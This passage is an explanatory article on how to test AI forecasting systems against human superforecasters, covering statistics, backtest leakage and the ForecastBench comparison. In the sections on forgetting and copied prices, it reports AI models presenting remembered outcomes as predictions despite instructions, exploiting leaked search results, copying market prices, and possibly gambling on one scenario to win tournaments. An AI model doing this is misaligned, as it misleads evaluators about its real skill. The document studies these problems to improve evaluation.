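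Each interval is centred on the average lead so far. Its width depends on how much the lead has varied from question to question, so a steady lead becomes convincing sooner. The intervals must be wider than ordinary ones to allow for the judge checking the lead repeatedly. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. In a simple version of the method, the interval extends about 3 standard errors at the sample size the judge has tuned it for, and more at other sizes. In one of Choe and Ramdas's simulations, with 10,000 outcomes, the ordinary interval missed the true lead at some point in far more than 5% of runs, while their sequence of intervals never missed it.

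Choe and Ramdas also provide a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If a forecaster has no real average lead at any point, this measure has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The running product of probability ratios in the previous section gives the same guarantee, but only if the other forecaster's probabilities are right. Choe and Ramdas's measure works with Brier scores, and its guarantee holds without that assumption.

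A test of the method on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 compared probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds had the better average Brier score, with an interval for the difference of 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the measure of evidence reached 2,979. The interval took about 10,000 games to settle clearly in favour of the betting odds.

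A perfect forecaster would have a lead of 0.0016, in the middle of that range, over one who was 4 percentage points off. To detect this lead in a single planned test, the sample-size formula gives about 4,900 games between evenly matched teams. Baseball has thousands of games a year, but a tournament on world events would take many years to collect that many independent questions.

Choe and Ramdas's main method suits baseball because each game finishes before the next forecast matters, which is not true of a tournament with many questions open at once. They offer more cautious measures of evidence for forecasts made several rounds ahead, but describe constructing a confidence sequence for such forecasts as a challenging problem. When questions overlap, it is probably better to fix the test date in advance.

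### Betting everything on one scenario

Forecasters can exploit correlations between questions to win tournaments. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 had to forecast political and economic events in 2025, many of which depended on the coming US presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate the probability of each event under either winner and average the two. A gambler could instead assume that one candidate would win and answer every question accordingly. If the guess was right, the gambler would probably beat all the honest forecasters.

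They work through a simple version with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the coins in a series land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Before the series begins, the honest forecast of heads for each toss is 50%, which has a log score of −0.69. A gambler who says 67% throughout expects −0.64 per toss if the series favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails. This averages about −0.75, which is worse than the honest score. But in a long series, the gambler will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster if the coins favour heads, which happens half the time. If a second gambler says 33% throughout, the honest forecaster will almost never come first.

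An ordinary significance test would not detect this. If the gambler guessed right and the series had 500 tosses, a judge who treated the tosses as independent would find the gambler significantly better about 97% of the time. The judge would count 500 pieces of evidence, when the lead depended on one lucky guess.

Some people play tournaments this way. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do this. Even if they don't, a company could get the same effect by entering many versions that happen to lean towards different scenarios and publicising the winner.

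A prize for first place also changes how people forecast near the end. MacKay won a football forecasting contest at the University of York in 2010. While leading with a few matches to go, MacKay switched to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along, so the two would score almost the same on the remaining matches. Contestants who are behind have an incentive to make extreme forecasts and hope for a surprise. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and making any reward proportional to the score, because a prize for passing a threshold or coming first does not encourage honest probabilities.

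Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. A gambler who guesses right half the time has a 3% chance of guessing right in five periods in a row. The forecasters also have to make their forecasts at different times, because if they made them all in September 2024, the same election could decide the results for 2025, 2026 and 2027. The judge can also report how much a forecaster's score varies between periods, as investors do when they compare a fund's returns with its risk.

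### Generating enough questions

Writing thousands of good forecasting questions by hand is slow, so Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Starting from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, the agents searched the web and proposed 14,073 questions, then added precise rules for deciding each answer. Other agents rated whether each question was worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Only questions with the highest rating on all three were kept, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. The agents wrote them in about a week in autumn 2025, and nearly all were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December.

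Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro later looked up the answers, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. To check the results, an expert resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each:

- Three questions turned out to be unanswerable. From this, the researchers estimate that about 4% of all the questions were, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write them. With such a small sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 8%.
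- The agents had handled four questions wrongly. They gave two the wrong answer, and answered two that had no valid answer. The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a range from 2% to 10%.

Experienced forecasters who read 149 of the questions judged them less favourably, accepting 75%, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Wrong answers distort comparisons on ordinary questions as well as on rare events. If 2% of answers are reversed, an event with an 80% chance will appear to happen 78.8% of the time. This is closer to the midpoint between 80% and 70%, so a forecaster who rightly says 80% needs about 910 questions to beat a rival who says 70%, instead of 500. Against a rival who says 90%, the errors help, and about 340 questions are enough. Wrong answers therefore make it harder to recognise a forecaster who is rightly more confident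 than its rivals, as a superhuman forecaster may often be.

The agents have particular trouble confirming that something obscure did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because the reliable source was a database they would have had to search. A forecaster could also exploit a pattern in the questions. Many ask whether a large institution will, within three months, do what it has announced, and the answer is almost always no. Overall, 71% of the questions resolved "no".

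The set was large enough to detect some small differences between AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.149, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets at random from the same questions, GPT-5 scored better in 99.1% of them. In a separate experiment on 500 of the questions, breaking each question into smaller ones improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132. This difference is larger, but with a third as many questions, the new method scored better in only 94.4% of the redrawn sets.

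Redrawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, so both percentages are probably too high. The set included 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, 84 about hurricanes and other extreme weather, and 61 about Iran's nuclear programme. When another AI model compared pairs of questions from the same topic, it rated 70% completely different and only 2% quite similar. But two questions can be about different events and still depend on the same ceasefire. All the questions covered the same few months, so generating more of them would not keep a judge from mistaking a lucky guess about that period for skill.

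Even when questions are generated automatically, people still have to forecast all of them to provide a human standard for comparison. For its 2024 contest, Metaculus paid ten professionals to forecast 100 questions. On 100 independent questions about events that each have an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who always said 80% would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead only if the human forecasts were off by about 22 percentage points.

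## Testing on past questions without leaking the answers

Even with automatically generated questions, a judge has to wait for the outcomes. Testers often avoid the wait by running a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved. They choose a past date, try to restrict the forecaster to what people knew then, and score its forecasts at once. This lets developers compare many versions of an AI system in the time it takes to run them.

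A backtest works only if the answers stay hidden. Leakage, where information about outcomes reaches the forecaster, is especially damaging to a test of superhuman forecasting. If a system gives 95% to an event that surprised every human forecaster, it gets the same score whether it foresaw the event or read about it afterwards. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways leakage can happen. A system can also copy human forecasts or market prices, which the next section covers.

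### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might use this question, because her death in 2022 settled it. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not have resolved by 2025. A forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is "no".

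Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues. A tester can prevent this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports can also hint at their own answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from this dataset and gave it no news. On later questions with four possible answers, it chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25%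 for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where guessing gets 50%, the same method reached only 55%.

### Search results from the future

Forecasters need news, so testers often give them a search engine with a date filter. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024, it returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. They give examples of such leaks but don't report how often they occur.

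*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search engines' date filters let through later information. The study collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the date the question opened. On Google, 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and 41% returned a page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

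Many of these pages had changed since they first appeared. For a question about North Korean missile launches before 2024, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 that now listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. A missing event can also reveal the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it shows that there was none by 2024.

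El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. When the model saw only pages without later information, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. When it saw only the pages with major leaks, it scored 0.108. The gap between these scores exaggerates the effect of leaks in a normal backtest, where a forecaster would see both kinds of page.

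*OWE-Bench* (2026) reports a more realistic comparison on 150 resolved Polymarket questions. A model that searched copies of web pages saved before the forecast date scored the same as the market price. When its search was limited only by a date filter, it beat the market by 0.052. A perfect forecaster could expect to beat people whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points by only 0.01, so the date filter made an ordinary forecaster look far better than a superhuman one should.

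The ranking of old pages can also leak information, because today's search engines rank them using later data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster could infer that the institute would soon become important. They again don't report how often this happens, and individual cases are hard to prove. *OWE-Bench* compared matched pairs of research papers and software packages and found that its own search slightly favoured those that later became prominent, even though it returned only saved copies.

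Testers have tried several remedies:

- *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date, and ranks them using only word statistics from that archive.
- *ForecastGym* (2026) runs the searches on the forecast date and saves the results for later tests.
- *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) has a language model remove leaks from live search results, on the grounds that small archives are too unlike the web that forecasters really use.

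The first two approaches are safer, but they may understate what a system could do with the whole web. Paleka and colleagues warn that filters miss some leaks. A filter can also inflate a forecaster's score by discarding an updated page whose original version would have misled the forecaster.

### Models that already know the outcome

A language model tested on a past question may have learned the answer in training. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, and testers choose questions that resolved later, but the data may run past the stated date. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and its answer identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure this was a leak,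 because a November meeting was already under discussion in October, and they don't measure how often models have learned about later events. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right answer for 76% of the scored facts, against about 27% for guessing, but said it knew only 38%. When it said it didn't know a fact, it was still right 61% of the time. A tester therefore can't ask the model which answers it hasn't learned. A model may also know less than its stated cutoff suggests. Meta's Llama 3.3 had a stated cutoff of December 2023 but did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021.

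A model can beat chance on past questions without having memorised the answers. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth, giving them only the date. Models trained only on earlier text, which could not have contained the answers, put up to 64% of pairs of outcomes in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing a model's score with the scores of such models is therefore a better way to measure memorisation than comparing it with chance.

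### Early claims to match or beat the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for news, reasons about it and combines several forecasts. The researchers tested it on questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. They reported that on average it came close to the combined forecast of the crowd on competitive forecasting sites, and did better in some settings.

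Later that year, Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made a stronger claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952. But the system's original forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. It moved ahead only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's.

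They used Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log odds of every forecast by a constant. With a constant of √3, for example, 60% becomes 67% and 90% becomes 98%. This helps a forecaster who is too cautious. Builders can legitimately include such a correction in a system if they set it before seeing the results. But the combined forecast of a crowd is often too cautious as well, so the same correction might have improved the crowd's score. A comparison that corrects only the system's forecasts therefore can't show whether the system or the crowd had better information.

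The lead was also tiny, at 0.0018. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a judge should look for a lead of about 0.015 on 177 questions if the system and the crowd typically differed by 10 percentage points.

Halawi reported that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Other critics, including Bosse and colleagues in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), objected to the one-sided recalibration and raised the possibility of leaks through Google's date filter and confusion about the model's cutoff. Phan and colleagues had used a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information, but such filters are imperfect. The critics did not show that leakage produced the lead, but the lead was small enough that the possibility of leakage cast doubt on it.

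### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and forecast independently. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to settle them, and Platt scaling then makes the final forecast more extreme. These are its Brier scores:

| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Human standard |
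|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench backtest | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecaster median) |
| Updated ForecastBench backtest | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 (superforecaster median) |
| Backtest on busy prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | 0.1106 (market price) |
| Live markets | 64 | 0.1002 | 0.1111 (market price) |

On ForecastBench, the system was slightly ahead of the superforecasters. If the two were equally good, a lead at least as large as the one in the first row would still arise by luck about 15% of the time, and Alur and colleagues call them statistically indistinguishable. Before Platt scaling, the system scored 0.1125, slightly behind the superforecasters. Unlike Phan and colleagues, Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the human forecasts. The system stayed ahead even when they chose the constant that suited the superforecasters best and took the system's constant from earlier theoretical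 work.

They also looked for leaks in the search results. When they asked about a company's shares as of July 2024, a search service returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. They had a language model flag suspicious results, checked 502 of them by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak. Even at that low rate, a system that read 100 results per question would meet at least one leak on about 80% of questions if the leaks were spread at random.

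The leaks seem to have had little effect on the score. In a version of the system without the supervisor or Platt scaling, replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags worsened the score by 0.0007, about a fifth of the lead over the superforecasters. However, the language model missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the sample checked by hand.

It is harder to rule out that the model remembered some answers from its training. The system used OpenAI's o3, and Alur and colleagues give that model's training cutoff as October 2023 in one place and 31 May 2024 in another. If the later date is right, the first outcomes came only about two months after the cutoff, a shorter gap than Paleka and colleagues recommend.

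Leaks can also change which system looks best. When Alur and colleagues tried different models on the prediction-market questions, gpt-oss-120b appeared to be the best by a wide margin, scoring 0.1076 against 0.1195 for the next best (lower is better). They found that 17% of its news searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called its performance "a mirage" because it was better than the other models at exploiting leaks.

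The live test avoided these problems. The system forecast open markets over seven nights in August 2025, and 64 of those markets had closed by 26 August. It scored better than the market price, but Alur and colleagues concede that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. These were also the first markets to close, which can bias the results. The test didn't include superforecasters, so it can't confirm the result on ForecastBench.

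### Telling a model to forget

If models could ignore what they know about events after a given date, testers could use decades of old questions. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a past date. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, because it presented remembered facts as predictions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after all the cutoffs. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but the models did much better on the older questions. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions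 but only 33% for politics and geopolitics.

Despite the instruction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and listed the parliaments that had ratified the accession. Most leaks were less obvious. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in only about 1% of their explanations, but the gap in their scores was larger than for other models (0.086 against 0.064).

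A forecaster's stated reasons can reveal only some leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits an explanation into separate claims, checks whether each was knowable on the forecast date, and estimates how much the leaked ones influenced the forecast. It can catch a model that cites a ratification from after that date, but not one that raises its forecast from 60% to 80% because of something it remembers and never mentions.

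### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treats a much better score on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable because a gap can appear without leakage. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 relative to the crowd.

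The likely reason is that models have more information about the world near their cutoff, and this information goes stale. This advantage is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes can distinguish the two without outside information. The same problem affects part of Li and colleagues' evidence, since a model with a later cutoff also has more background information on a question.

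Zhang and Stadie work out where leakage matters most by assuming that it moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value, meaning the forecast the model would have made without the leak, towards the outcome. If the forecast moves a fraction *w* of the way, the remaining error is 1 − *w* times the honest error, and the Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest score. Suppose a model's honest forecast was 60% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 80% and the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

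Leaks also improve scores most on surprising outcomes. The same halfway pull improves the score by 0.48 if the honest forecast was 20%, but by less than 0.01 if it was 90%. A leaking model will therefore seem to have foreseen events that surprised everyone else, as a judge would hope a superhuman forecaster would.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes of forecasting questions from the documents given to one copy. One document stating a question's outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

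Two methods have been proposed for estimating leakage in a real model. The first looks for a sudden jump in errors at the model's training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should go stale gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. The second compares the model with a control that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.15 on later ones, where lower is better, while the control scores 0.14 and 0.16. The model's score worsened by 0.05 and the control's by 0.02, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.03. Adding this to the model's score on the earlier questions gives an adjusted score of 0.13. The second method works only if the control's legitimate knowledge goes stale in the same way as the model's. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 as a control, the method indicated leakage where a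 comparison with a better-matched control had shown no significant amount.

Five models that had failed the simple check showed no significant leakage by these methods. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when its forecasts were compared with those that related models had made in real time. That jump applies only near the cutoff, so it should not be subtracted from the whole backtest. In the planted test, the jump was about twice the true average leakage.

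These methods are still too imprecise to establish that a forecaster is superhuman. The comparisons that found no leakage could reliably detect it only when it was about 0.05 or more. The AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0034, so leakage could account for all of a lead that size without the test detecting it.

### When a backtest is evidence

A backtest is reasonable evidence of skill if it meets these conditions:

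- People wrote the questions before the outcomes, and every possible answer could have resolved by the time of the test.
- The events happened after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cutoff.
- The forecaster could search only pages saved before the forecast date, with a ranking that used no later information.
- The builders fixed the system before they saw its scores, and any recalibration was also tried on the human forecasts.
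- The lead is much larger than any leakage that the tester's checks could have missed.

The newest models have the most recent cutoffs, so they have the fewest questions that meet the second condition. The systems most likely to be superhuman are therefore the hardest to backtest. A tester who wants to compare several models on the same questions has to wait until after the latest of their cutoffs.

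A poor backtest result can be trusted with fewer safeguards against leaks. Leaks usually improve a system's score, so a system that does worse than the human standard despite them is probably not superhuman, as long as its search was about as good as it would be in real use.

A live test eliminates leakage, because nobody knows the outcomes when the system makes its forecasts. It also shows how well the system works with the web as it is on the day, and prevents its builders from picking the version that did best on known answers. A live test still needs enough questions and a fair human standard. But the system's lead over humans may be 0.01 or less, and when a model may have seen the outcomes, no current method can rule out enough leakage to produce a lead that small in a backtest.

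## Choosing the human standard: the superforecaster comparison on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Developers get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so that answering them all by hand is impractical (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

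Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using regularly updated statistics. Forecasters answer each question for up to eight dates between a week and ten years ahead. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute scores the two halves separately and averages the results.

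Entrants on the main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, can use any tools. For each market question, the institute also gives them the price as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due, or the users' combined forecast on that date if the site has no betting.

### The superforecasters' round of July 2024

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days forecasting 200 of the questions. Each got 20 questions at random and began alone. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer more questions. Every question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average. The institute used the median as its human standard, and also surveyed 500 members of the public. Karger and colleagues report these Brier scores, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best AI model at the time:

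| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given prices and current data | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given neither | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead was clearly significant, but some market questions were still open. The institute scored forecasts on these questions by their squared distance from the latest crowd forecast, so part of this first result measured closeness to the human consensus rather than accuracy.

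AI systems then improved quickly. By October 2025, the public median had dropped from second place to 22nd, and the Forecasting Research Institute put the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 0.020 behind the superforecasters. A few months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported a gap of 0.017 for two systems, one from xAI and one from Cassi AI. By then, the newest systems and the superforecasters had not forecast any of the same questions.

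### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Because some rounds have harder questions than others, the institute estimates how difficult each question was and subtracts this from every forecaster's score:

adjusted score = average of (Brier score on the question − difficulty of the question)

On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus this difficulty, averaged over the questions, so a negative score means they did better than the market. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) gives the superforecasters' Brier score as 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026. The market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The subtraction also removes much of the luck from the comparison, because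 the market's error is large too when an outcome surprises everyone.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. It assumes that each score is the sum of three parts:

Brier score of forecaster *f* on question *i* = *a*(*f*) + *g*(*i*) + noise

Here *a*(*f*) depends only on the forecaster and *g*(*i*) only on the question. The institute chooses the values that best fit all the scores together. If many good models did badly on a question, its estimated difficulty is high, and a bad score on it counts less against the forecaster.

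This method compares the superforecasters with today's systems through the models that came between them. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.020 in 2024, a newer model beat the old one by 0.010 in 2025, and a third beat the newer one by 0.015 in 2026. The third model is then 0.005 ahead of the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.005, the standard error of that lead is √3 times as large, or about 0.009, which is more than the lead itself. In practice, many models connect one round to the next, which reduces the error, but each extra step adds to it.

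The method also assumes that a model's skill stays the same, although its knowledge becomes outdated. If the old model did worse in 2025 than it had in 2024, part of the newer model's lead over it would reflect that decline, and the estimate would favour recent AI systems over the superforecasters. The institute limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

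For market questions, the adjustment could be unfair if some forecasters got more questions on which the market is easy to beat. Dominus found that forecasters did better relative to the market when its price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. But accounting for the superforecasters' mix of questions improved their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

The institute tested its method in simulations, where it knew how skilled each forecaster was. According to Dominus, ranking forecasters by adjusted score gave a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score. This is good evidence that the adjustment can separate strong forecasters from weak ones. It is weaker evidence about a gap of 0.01 between the top two, because swapping a few places at the top of a long list hardly changes the correlation.

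The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight 100. For market questions, if *C* is the average difficulty of all of them, the formula is:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769, so the superforecasters scored 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. In April they had scored 80.3. Their forecasts had not changed, but the market had done worse on the questions that resolved in between, which raised *C*. Scores on this index are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

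### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It had tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

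Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute pointed out that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often things happen.

The institute's post gives several caveats. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time. Scores may change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

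A high p-value doesn't prove parity, because it can also mean that the test had too few questions to tell two forecasters apart. Dominus's figures for market questions allow a rough check. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). These scores imply that Cassi led by about 0.005, with an interval from roughly −0.020 to 0.029. The superforecasters could therefore be as far ahead of Cassi on these questions as they were ahead of GPT-4.5 overall in October 2025, or behind by an even larger margin.

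To show that two forecasters are about equally accurate, a judge should decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. If that limit is 0.01, a standard test requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The interval for Cassi and the superforecasters is about 0.04 wide, so it can't fit. Even if their scores had been identical, both would have needed about four times as many resolved questions to make the interval narrow enough. The superforecasters only answered 90 market questions in total, so waiting for the rest to resolve won't be enough.

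The dataset half has more forecasts, but they provide less evidence than their number suggests. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset forecasts on only about 110 questions, each with several dates. If a forecaster's leads on different dates of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 521 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. All 521 also start from the same month.

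The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. A search in early December found no results from it, and on 19 November Alexander was still citing the July post as evidence that AI matches top humans. The institute's wording has varied. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a project that uses AI models to forecast catastrophes, said in September 2026 that the most capable models "now approach" superforecaster accuracy.

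### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the best-known critic of the comparison, sells forecasts and would lose business if AI could replace its superforecasters. But its arguments still deserve an answer, and the institute had already acknowledged some of the problems it raises.

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objected that the comparison is an extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. The institute agrees that this is a limitation. The age of the forecasts alone does not make the comparison unfair, because the superforecasters were predicting events from 2024 onwards with the information available in 2024. But the adjustment adds error, and superforecasters may have improved since then, partly by using AI. Good Judgment adds that a single new round would soon be out of date too. A judge could solve this by having people forecast in every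 round used for the comparison, as Metaculus does with its professionals.

Karger and colleagues describe several days of discussion, so Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked largely alone is only partly right. However, none of the superforecasters could update their forecasts after the nine days, even on questions that stayed open for months. The same rule applies to the AI systems, which make only one forecast per question in each round, but the test leaves out updating, a skill that superforecasters use in their normal work.

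The institute argues that market questions test judgement better than dataset questions because they often concern novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from a sports database or climate records, and they are unlike the questions governments bring to Good Judgment. Many market questions also leave little room to show skill because they are nearly settled. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

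Some superforecasters share these doubts. The institute's survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters thought such a win would not mean much, because of the data-heavy questions and the frozen baseline. One noted that with so many AI systems taking the test every two weeks, some system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

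The institute itself discovered the problem of copied prices. In October 2025, it reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The institute responded with a separate baseline leaderboard, where models get no prices and no tools. But this doesn't show whether the top systems copy prices, because they compete on the tournament leaderboard. Dominus also reports that the institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

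Cassi's system openly uses market prices. According to Bastani and colleagues, it makes its own forecast and compares it with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In early 2026, this step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01. If that refers to the overall score, half of which comes from market questions, the improvement on those questions was nearly 0.02, about four times Cassi's later lead over the superforecasters on them. The result came from an earlier version of the system, but the institute says the overall design is similar.

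### What forecasters add to the market price

It is fair for a forecaster to use the market price, since the price is public and someone who needs a forecast would want it taken into account. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But when forecasters can see the price, a good score on market questions may be weak evidence of their own skill. A more useful measure is how much they improve on the price.

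Dominus works out what someone would score by simply copying it. These are scores on market questions in August 2026, on the Brier Index:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Institute's own runs of AI models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Institute's own runs of AI models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that entrants received | 70.9 |
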